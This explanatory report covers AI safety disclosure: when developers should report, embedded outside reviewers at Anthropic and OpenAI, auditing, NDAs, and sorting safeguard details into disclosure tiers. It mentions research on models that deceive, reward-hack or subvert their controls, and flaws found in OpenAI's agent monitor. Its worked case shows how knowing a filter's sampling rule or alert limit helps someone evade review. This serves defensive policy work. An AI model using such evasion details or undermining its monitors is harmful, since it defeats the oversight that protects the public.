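Developers could instead report on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, and include any unreleased model much more capable than the public ones. In the example, a report for the first quarter would appear in April, two months before the release. The company could leave out commercial plans or publish after a short delay. The report would still come too late to prevent harm in February, so readers would have to use evidence about one model to judge the next. That works only if progress is fairly steady and the safeguards are strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the one tested. If progress sped up, the reports would have to be more frequent.

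Requiring a report before any internal use would close the gap, but it would make the rush worse, and companies would resist describing models they hadn't announced. Strict duties at release could also lead a company to keep its best models for internal use. But developers have to disclose some information at release, because customers need to know on the first day what the product's safeguards cover. A sensible law would have developers publish facts about the product when they launch it and facts about the company on a schedule.

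European signatories update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and the California and New York laws both provide for summaries of internal-use risk every three months. The American summaries go only to officials and cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that seldom assesses its internal use will have little to send. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state office has to agree.

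## How confidential access for outside reviewers works

Even a complete regulatory filing contains only what the developer chose to write down. A reviewer who works inside the company can also read internal records and question staff, and so may find what the company left out. Bank regulators have long worked this way, and AI companies now cite them as a precedent.

### What bank examiners see and may not publish

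In the United States, the government chooses who examines a bank. The Federal Reserve and other agencies assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, which can't refuse them. The examiners read loan files, internal audits and board papers, and tell the bank privately what it has to fix. Most banks also get a private grade from 1 (best) to 5.

The law treats these grades, letters and reports as confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency even when the bank has a copy. The bank may show them to its directors, employees and some advisers, but it generally may not publish them, even if they are favorable. Outsiders must rely on the bank's accounts, its stress-test results and any formal enforcement orders, which the agencies usually publish.

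The main reason for secrecy is to prevent bank runs. If depositors learned that examiners had graded their bank a 4, many would withdraw their money, and the bank might fail before it could fix its problems. Secrecy also protects customers' data, and bankers are more likely to hand over an embarrassing document if they know it won't be published.

Critics say keeping bank examinations confidential hides slow or timid supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, examiners had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors and shareholders found out only afterwards. Publishing the findings a year earlier might have let large depositors leave gradually, or might have started the run sooner. But the fear of a run is a poor reason to hide how long supervisors had let the problems continue.

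Confidentiality also restricts the examiners. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with colleagues before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. She alleged that her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The public heard how the supervisors talked about the bank only because of her recordings.

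AI companies give outside reviewers access inside the company, much as banks do for examiners, but without most of the laws that govern bank examinations. In banking, the regulator owns the confidential information from an examination, and the bank must not disclose it. An AI company owns the confidential information itself, chooses the reviewer, and decides in a contract what the reviewer may publish.

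### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and mentioned the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic won't publish everything relevant to its safety work, for much the same reasons that it redacts its own reports, but the evaluators will see the information it withholds and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

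The six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

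Companies usually see a review before publication so that they can correct mistakes and identify secrets. METR did this in a pilot covering February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had to approve any non-public facts before METR could publish them. Showing companies a draft improves accuracy, but it also gives them a chance to argue for milder wording.

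One remedy is to publish the review as it stood before the company responded. METR (2026) did this in May for its review of Anthropic's February risk report, releasing the original and an updated version and explaining the differences. In the original, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

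METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI began letting outsiders test its models before release with GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other subjects. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only a nearly finished model because the harm may come earlier, which is also why critics object to reports at release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the developer's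 monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't assess by sending the model questions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later models. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower job of judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception,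 manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | On-site team, six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Models that undermine their controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to internal risk staff | Limited by agreed rules | Limited to the agreed subject |
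| What the company can remove | Information in categories set in advance | Confidential information | Confidential information |

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so OpenAI has given access to an assessor partly owned by a rival. This reduces Goodfire's incentive to flatter OpenAI, but it also gives OpenAI more reason to be careful about what Goodfire sees.

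The scheme disappointed people who had expected something closer to Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and topics but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo had also argued in September that meaningful testing needs employee-level access, and it calls the new arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. It insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That seems a reasonable condition for accepting a narrower scope, because readers can then tell what Apollo had no chance to find.

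### What government institutes see

Government testers have seen more of the safeguards against misuse than these assessors are likely to. In 2025, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, prototypes of its filters and versions of its models with and without protection. The testers also saw the filters' scores for particular requests, documents on how the filters worked, and a list of known flaws. OpenAI let the British institute test ChatGPT's agent with some safeguards switched off and read the reasoning of the AI models that monitored the agent. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of flaws.

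Outside reviewers can test a safeguard more efficiently if they have confidential access to its filter's scores. A reviewer who can see the score knows whether a failed attack came close, and can improve the attack much faster than one who sees only a refusal. Publishing the scores would give attackers the same advantage.

The public received only a general account of the types of flaw, with no score or grade for either company. The British institute has relied on voluntary agreements for such access, so it is more like METR than a bank regulator, although it has government funding and can receive classified intelligence about potential attackers.

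### A test case: the speed of Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of how much the public can learn from confidential access, because the access was unusually deep and the redactions were heavy. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, however, rather than any safeguard.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though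 they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

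METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and other changes, such as more staff, for 0.2.

Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the published version. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also reported that Anthropic made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. A table describes the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

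Readers can still conclude a fair amount, because every version of the analysis that METR reported showed some acceleration, and they can compare the trend with public benchmark scores. Anthropic's agreement with the finding adds only a little support. The company had a reason to resist the finding, since a speed-up can trigger stricter duties under its safety policy, but looking fast also benefits a company about to sell shares. Readers can't check the 80% figure, or whether METR is right to be confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Without the details of the bottlenecks, they also can't judge how soon AI might do the most important research by itself. METR reports that AI can't yet do this, but that Anthropic's researchers see early signs of it.

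The reviewer's access was most useful where METR could compare Anthropic's private account with its public one and suggest a correction that nobody with only the public report could have made. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

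A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full assessment or the missing information, so its members had no more evidence than the public. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A public committee session is a poor place to disclose commercial secrets, but Anthropic could have offered to let a few cleared advisers read the text under supervision.

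For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Its October announcement described narrower categories of information it could redact, and METR's next reports will show whether more evidence stays in as a result. If one of those categories, "the design of our models", covers every measurement of research progress, the change will make little difference.

The same redactions would be harder to justify for a safeguard. A rival that learns how Anthropic's algorithms are improving may benefit for months, whatever Anthropic does. Details of a flaw in a filter usually become much less dangerous once the company has fixed it, so the company could often delay publishing them instead of redacting them permanently. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, came closer to this approach at OpenAI. In three weeks, they found vulnerabilities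 in the system that OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents, and publicly disclosed that they had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not checked. Readers would have learned more from a second visit to test the fixes than from another page of detail about the attacks.

### The proposal for auditing

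In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed replacing individual agreements with a regular system of audits. An auditor would check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, how it protects model weights, and how executives make decisions about safety.

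The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. The first was close to best practice when the proposal appeared. The auditor has limited time and some non-public information, and takes much of what the company says on trust. Higher levels require more access and time, and depend less on the company's word. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception well enough for countries to rely on the result in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as an early goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that auditors don't yet have the technical tools for the highest levels.

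Suppose a company claims that its filter screens all traffic. At the first level, an auditor might read the design documents and test the product. At a higher level, the auditor would select customer accounts at random and check the company's own logs to see whether the filter had run on each. This check would have had a good chance of exposing Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the logs were complete and unaltered.

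The levels would help readers because two favourable reports can represent very different amounts of checking. METR's work at Anthropic goes beyond the first level because METR has more access to staff and internal data. But an auditor at a high level could not let the company drop a check halfway through, as Anthropic did when it cancelled METR's planned review of how the company divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not reached a conclusion before then.

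Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might escape human control and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A bank's auditor can apply accounting rules that others would apply in much the same way, but an AI evaluator often has to interpret ambiguous evidence. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment, for example, had several plausible interpretations. If such evidence stays secret, other experts can't learn from it or disagree with how it was interpreted.

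This objection applies more strongly to forecasts about loss of control than to simple facts about safeguards. An auditor doesn't need a mature science to check whether a filter was switched on, how many harmful requests it missed or how long repairs took. Audits could start with those questions, while evidence that is harder to interpret goes to a wider group of researchers.

### Dependence on the company

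In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes and METR has too few people and no authority. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that financial auditors have to step aside because of much weaker connections than some of these.

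METR's record partly answers the concern about reviewers' independence. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, objected to the wording of the August report, and disclosed that most of the best evidence was missing from its November assessment. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, so it might have been harsher without that risk.

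A reviewer's fear of losing access can make a favourable review less reliable. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 30% chance that a company's claim about a safeguard is wrong, and that a reviewer detects 80% of wrong claims and never raises a false alarm. After a favourable review, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to about 8%. If an equally skilled reviewer reports only half of the problems it detects because it fears losing access, the chance is about 20%.

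A law guaranteeing access would help more than a promise of good faith, as would a rule that a company must give public reasons for ending a review early, or a panel that assigned reviewers so that the company didn't choose them. Even a large number of reviewers with legal powers could still miss problems. JPMorgan Chase had roughly a hundred resident examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. None of the examiners reportedly worked in the unit that made the trades, which helps to explain why supervisors missed the problem. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access has to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

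Companies often limit a review, without censoring it, by narrowing its scope. Apollo and Transluce will study whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether the company's tests would detect it. Neither brief covers the filters that stop customers from using a model to plan an attack. A narrow scope is defensible on practical grounds, because six people trying to examine everything in four months would do none of it well. The danger is that customers hear only that "independent assessors" have been inside OpenAI, so each report should state near the beginning which safeguards the reviewer didn't examine.

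### Leaks and non-disclosure agreements

Each outside reviewer who holds a company's secrets gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It already sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

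Company laptops and secure rooms further reduce the risk of a leak because the material never has to leave the developer's systems. Each additional reviewer adds to the risk, which limits how many a company can sensibly admit. If each of five reviewers had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. For the most dangerous details, such as a working method for getting past a biological weapons filter, one or two very secure reviewers may be better than five.

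Reviewers normally sign non-disclosure agreements, which can protect secrets but can also prevent reviewers from speaking about flaws they find. AI companies' reputation for such agreements suffered in 2024, when news broke that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the public reaction. Outside reviewers can have less legal protection than employees. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are a developer's own employees and work on catastrophic risks, so it probably doesn't cover an assessor who works for a nonprofit.

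A well-written agreement would keep the details of a flaw confidential but let the reviewer say that the flaw exists. METR's right to report redactions and Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work are exceptions of this kind. The agreement should also let the reviewer tell a regulator about the flaw. US securities rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but there is no equally broad rule for AI safety.

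The delay before publication also needs a limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible, but if the period lasts until the repair is finished, the company can delay publication by working slowly. Google's security researchers generally give other companies 90 days before they publish a flaw. An AI filter might need longer, but after a fixed time the reviewer could at least disclose that a serious flaw remained unfixed, without describing it.

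### Officials without time to read

Confidential disclosure to a regulator achieves little if nobody there has time to study it. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of US banks grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%, according to its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. AI regulators are newer and have to compete with AI companies for experts. The European AI Office receives full reports on the safeguards of the most capable models and buys part of its expertise from outside. METR, for example, advises it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

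Borrowing experts is a sensible response to a shortage, but it gives a small group of people a lot of responsibility. If METR overlooks a problem while working at a company, a regulator that relies on METR's methods may overlook it too. The regulator could bring in specialists from banking, medicine or computer security for questions that don't require deep knowledge of AI, such as whether a company's records support its figures.

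Officials can also ask for shorter reports. A company can bury a serious exemption in a 400-page confidential report, and an agency with ten specialists may miss it. The agency could instead require a two-page list of exemptions, known failures and changes since the previous report, and then fully check a few claims chosen at random. Public documents have an advantage over confidential ones because anyone can read them and notice a problem. For example, a single attentive reader drew attention to the passage on page 13 of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

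## Sorting the details of a safeguard into tiers

Many proposals use a tiered scheme that combines public documents, which reach more readers, with confidential ones, which can hold more detail. The developer splits the description of a safeguard into separate facts, decides who may see each one and when, and sets rules for sharing them more widely later. The Federal Reserve did part of this in 2019, when it published selected equations and worked examples but not its full models.

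The developer has to assign each fact about a safeguard to a tier separately. If it labels everything about a filter "confidential", it hides how often the filter blocks harmless requests as well as the methods that defeat the filter, although only the methods would help an attacker much.

### Three proposals

Sidhpurwala and colleagues summarise their approach as "open design and closed exploit details". They would publish how the system works, how the developer tests it, who is responsible for it and what its general hazards are. They would share red-team prompts, filter thresholds and ways round the filter only with trusted people. The public card would also record each flaw after it is fixed. In their invented example, users get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens the chatbot's safety check, then publishes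 a new version of the card that names this type of attack and lists what changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want software to fill in most of the card from sources that include the filter's thresholds, so the developer would have to remove the thresholds before publishing.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for research that makes safety claims:

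| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Everyone gets the code, data and results |
| L1, public with redactions | Everyone gets a version without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details |
| L2, controlled access | Vetted outsiders get the sensitive material, so that they can try to reproduce or break the result |
| L3, delayed release | The researchers announce what they are withholding and why, and release it when the risk has fallen |

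Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. The ladder combines two separate choices, because L2 limits who sees a detail and L3 delays its publication. A developer may need both for the same detail. For example, it might show an attack to assessors now and publish it after the flaw is fixed.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier scheme, sorts information by subject. Developers would tell only governments about their training methods, computing power and upcoming models. Reports on risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute their own reports. The scheme includes little about what the public should see.

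All three proposals reject both full publication and full secrecy, and all require that some outsider see the sensitive material. They differ on whom to withhold it from. Sidhpurwala and colleagues worry mainly about attackers. Kolt and colleagues take more care to keep commercial secrets from rivals, but they would let rivals see one another's safeguards. Sharing information about flaws with rivals is sensible, since an attack on one company's filter may also work on another's.

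The proposals also differ on who decides what to disclose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues let the developer choose how much to reveal, and Charnock and colleagues also let companies decide what to make public until the risks are clearer. Navaie wants a committee with outside members to approve each restriction. That would be slower, but a developer that decides alone can withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it dangerous.

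### Five questions to ask of each detail

1. Does a reader need it to test the claim?
2. How much effort would it save an attacker?
3. How soon will it go out of date?
4. Can the developer change the safeguard if the detail leaks?
5. Can a trusted reviewer vouch for it instead?

A developer should publish a detail if readers need it and attackers would gain little from it. If readers don't need it, the developer can usually leave it out. Details that are useful to both groups are harder to sort. The developer can use the questions about timing and repair to help decide how long to restrict them, and the question about reviewers to help decide who should check them in the meantime.

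Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, recommends weighing how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he explains why secrecy protects some defences better than others. If an intruder falls into a pit covered with leaves, others learn where it is, but intruders can pass a hidden camera many times without learning anything about it. A filter is like the pit, because an attacker sees each refusal and can try something else. Account monitoring is more like the camera, so secrecy generally protects it better.

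Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that disclosing details helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure. The effect may be smaller for a repaired AI filter, because software users often take months to install a repair, whereas a developer that runs the filter on its own computers can repair it for everyone at once.

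Details also go out of date at different speeds. A filter's threshold matters until the next update, but a dangerous laboratory method in its training data stays dangerous even if the developer scraps the filter. The developer can easily change a threshold that leaks, but may have to retrain the filter if a weakness leaks.

A reviewer's statement can replace some evidence that is too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report instead. The statement should specify what the reviewer checked, as in "We read all 900 test prompts and they match the published description", rather than only express satisfaction with the tests.

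### A worked case

Suppose a developer has a filter that scores each conversation from 0 to 100 for biological danger and blocks it at 70. The system records scores from 40 to 69 on the account and alerts staff if an account gets three of them within 30 days. Staff also read some of the conversations the filter allows, chosen at random: 10% of those from accounts less than a month old and 1% of those from older accounts. Forty laboratories have a looser filter. Six outside testers spent 400 hours attacking the system and found three methods that worked. The developer has blocked two of them.

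The developer could sort the details among four audiences: the public, vetted researchers (outsiders whose expertise and security someone has checked), assessors working inside the company, and the regulator.

| Detail | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to stop people with basic scientific training from making a biological weapon | Public | Readers need it to know what counts as a failure, and it gives attackers no method |
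| Coverage: which products and broad subjects the filter screens | Public | Biologists need it to plan their work, and attackers can discover it by asking questions |
| Exemptions: forty laboratories | Public for their number and type, regulator for their names | Results for the main filter don't apply to these users, but a list of names would tell thieves whose accounts to steal |
| Red-team effort and results | Public | Hours, skill and successes show how hard the test was without revealing the methods |
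| Wrongful blocks | Public for the rates, vetted researchers for examples | Outside biologists can spot needless blocks, but many examples together would show where the filter draws the line |
| Past failures, now repaired | Vetted researchers at once, public after 90 days | Researchers can check the repairs, and other developers can test their own filters |
| Open failure | Assessors and regulator | Assessors can test a repair, and the regulator can demand one |
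| Decision thresholds | Assessors | They can check whether the developer set the thresholds sensibly |
| Training examples | Assessors, on the developer's computers | Some contain dangerous biology that will never go out of date |
| How staff sample conversations | Assessors | An attacker could use the rule to avoid review |

The sampling rule shows how much a harmless-looking number can help an attacker. If someone needs 50 conversations to plan an attack and the filter allows all of them, the chance that staff read at least one is:

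new account: 1 − 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

older account: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

An attacker who knew the rule would open an account and wait a month. The developer can still tell the public that staff read a random sample, and assessors can confirm that they do.

The regulator's role differs from the assessors', so by default the developer sends it only the details that require official power to act on. Here, those are the open failure and the names of the exempt laboratories. The regulator should still be able to ask for anything the assessors see.

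### Should the public know about an open failure?

The developer could announce that a failure exists without describing it. Businesses that rely on the model would want to know, and publicity might speed up the repair. Hiding the failure can also make the developer's other figures misleading. If it reports that testers found three ways past the filter and that it has fixed two, readers can tell that one remains. To hide that one, it would have to report that testers found only two, which would make the filter look stronger than it is.

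On the other hand, attackers learn from an announcement that a search is worth their time. A skilled group that expected only a 5% chance of success might give up, but it might keep going if it knew that six testers had found a way through in 400 hours. The announcement could also become evidence in a lawsuit, and a rival that tested its filter less thoroughly would look safer because it had nothing to announce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports that participants favoured legal protection for developers that disclose risks early.

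The case for announcing that a flaw exists seems stronger, if the developer first gets a short period, say 30 days, to repair it or temporarily block the affected subject. Most serious attackers already assume that filters have flaws. Until the period ends, the developer should withhold the whole red-team result rather than publish an edited one. It should then disclose the number and severity of open failures, but not the subject or the type of prompt.

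### Should the public know the thresholds?

Thresholds are hard to assign to a tier, even when the details are disclosed only to professional evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three levels of disclosure to evaluators and mentions filter thresholds at both the middle and the highest level.

The case for publishing a filter's thresholds is that they determine how it treats everyone. If they were secret, a developer could raise the blocking score from 70 to 80 to please customers, and nobody outside would know that the filter had become weaker. A biologist who loses an account can also reasonably ask what rule they broke. The case against is that attackers who know a threshold know how far they can go.

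Publishing a filter's blocking threshold, such as a score of 70, would give most attackers little help because they can't see the scores of their own requests. It would also tell readers little, since a score of 70 on one company's filter may correspond to 30 on another's. Readers would learn more from the filter's error rates and a notice whenever the developer loosens or tightens it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports a similar view from workshop participants, who thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact values, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

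The account rule is much more dangerous to disclose. An attacker who knows that three borderline conversations in 30 days trigger a review can have two on each account every month and never reach the limit. The developer should show this rule only to assessors, but it can still give the biologist a general reason and a way to appeal.

### Rules for redactions, delays and appeals

Readers need to know that something is missing before they can object. Navaie would require a public log showing what kind of material is withheld, how restricted it is, when or under what condition the restriction will be reconsidered, and who approved it. In the worked case, an entry might read: "Rule for sampling conversations. Withheld because users could avoid review. Two assessors have seen it. Next review: 1 June 2027." For each entry, the committee would complete a form covering who could misuse the material,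 how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder measure such as partial redaction would work, which level applies, and when to review the decision. A missing answer would be grounds for refusing the restriction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer's contract can require it to disclose an assessment's purpose and dates even if it blocks the assessor's findings entirely.

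The rule for outside reviewers' findings also works for delayed release. The developer discloses by a fixed date that a flaw exists, but releases the method only after the repair. In the worked case, the 90 days would start when an assessor confirmed the repair, to give researchers time to try variations before the method became public.

The person who decides should be named and should work outside the product team. A product manager whose bonus depends on sales has a reason to classify the rate of wrongful blocks as sensitive. Someone in another department still works for the developer, so the developer should add an outside expert for the most serious restrictions. Navaie's committee needs at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert. A company with proprietary knowledge could use its own safety team in place of the outside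 expert, but claims about reducing catastrophic risks would still need a named external reviewer.

Outsiders also need a way to appeal. Under Navaie's rules, they could argue that a restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A committee with at least half its members new to the case would decide the appeal. This is a weak safeguard if the other half made the original decision. An appeal body with no members from the first committee would be more convincing.

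Developers will share more if secrecy limits what they can claim about safety. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a limit for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors who publish their evidence could make claims of ordinary strength. Those who show it only to a confidential panel could make strong but qualified claims. Those who can show it to nobody could mention a result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The same rule would work for system cards. If the developer in the worked case refused to let even assessors test its account monitoring, it could say that the monitoring exists but not count it as a reason to release the model.

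### How tiers fail

Details tend to end up in the most secret tier because an employee who publishes something that an attacker later uses may lose their job, but nobody gets blamed for keeping a harmless fact secret. Swire expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. Disclosure can also shrink without any formal tiers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index from Stanford researchers in which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, and the leading developers' weighted average fell nine points in a year.

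To counter this drift, a restriction could lapse on its review date unless someone renewed it in writing. Navaie also proposes random checks on whether researchers' published materials match their claims. An outsider could likewise pick ten restricted details a year at random and ask whether each still needed protection.

The opposite danger is that harmless details become harmful in combination. Suppose the developer publishes the list of languages its filter covers and, in a separate document, the rate of wrongful blocks in each language. If the rate is 2% in most languages and almost zero in one, an attacker may guess that the filter barely works in that language. Neither document would reveal this alone. Kolt and colleagues describe a related problem in which readers of an anonymous report may be able to identify the developer from the tests it ran.

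One person should therefore read everything the developer has published about a safeguard before the developer publishes more. The developer could also run an experiment in which one team of testers gets all its public documents and an equally skilled team gets none. If the first team broke the safeguard in 40 hours and the second in 200, the documents would be revealing too much. With only two teams, the difference could be luck, so the developer would have to repeat the test. Even rough results would be useful, because developers now mostly guess how much their descriptions help attackers.

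Small developers may not have enough staff time for all this. If three people spend two hours on each of ten details four times a year, the reviews take 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work, which is much harder for a start-up with eight employees to spare than for a large company. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments could help developers prepare their disclosures, and Navaie would ask less of exploratory research than of claims that justify releasing a model. Small developers could also copy a standard table like the one above and review only the details they wanted to treat differently. For models used inside the company, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four disclosures: the safeguards in place, what worrying behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond, how the models' abilities differ from those of public models, and how much of the work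 on training systems a human expert reviews.

The cost of taking part matters even more if only developers who contribute reports can receive them. A start-up that couldn't afford to take part would not hear about attacks on other companies' filters, and its own filter might be the easiest to beat.

Finally, researchers who are shut out can no longer correct mistakes, and a planned tier for vetted researchers may not exist in practice. In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing experimental details from two papers that described how to make a strain of bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. NSABB (2012) later explained that the board wanted to warn the world about the danger without publishing instructions. The journals *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle, on condition that the government find a way to give the details to scientists who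 needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. No such system existed, so while the board and the journals were deciding, they had no working option between publishing the details and withholding them from almost everyone. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that John Steinbruner and his colleagues had seen the need for such a system about five years earlier. On 30 March 2012, the board reversed its position and recommended publication, according to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The missing system was not the only reason, because by then the board had new information about the risks and benefits.

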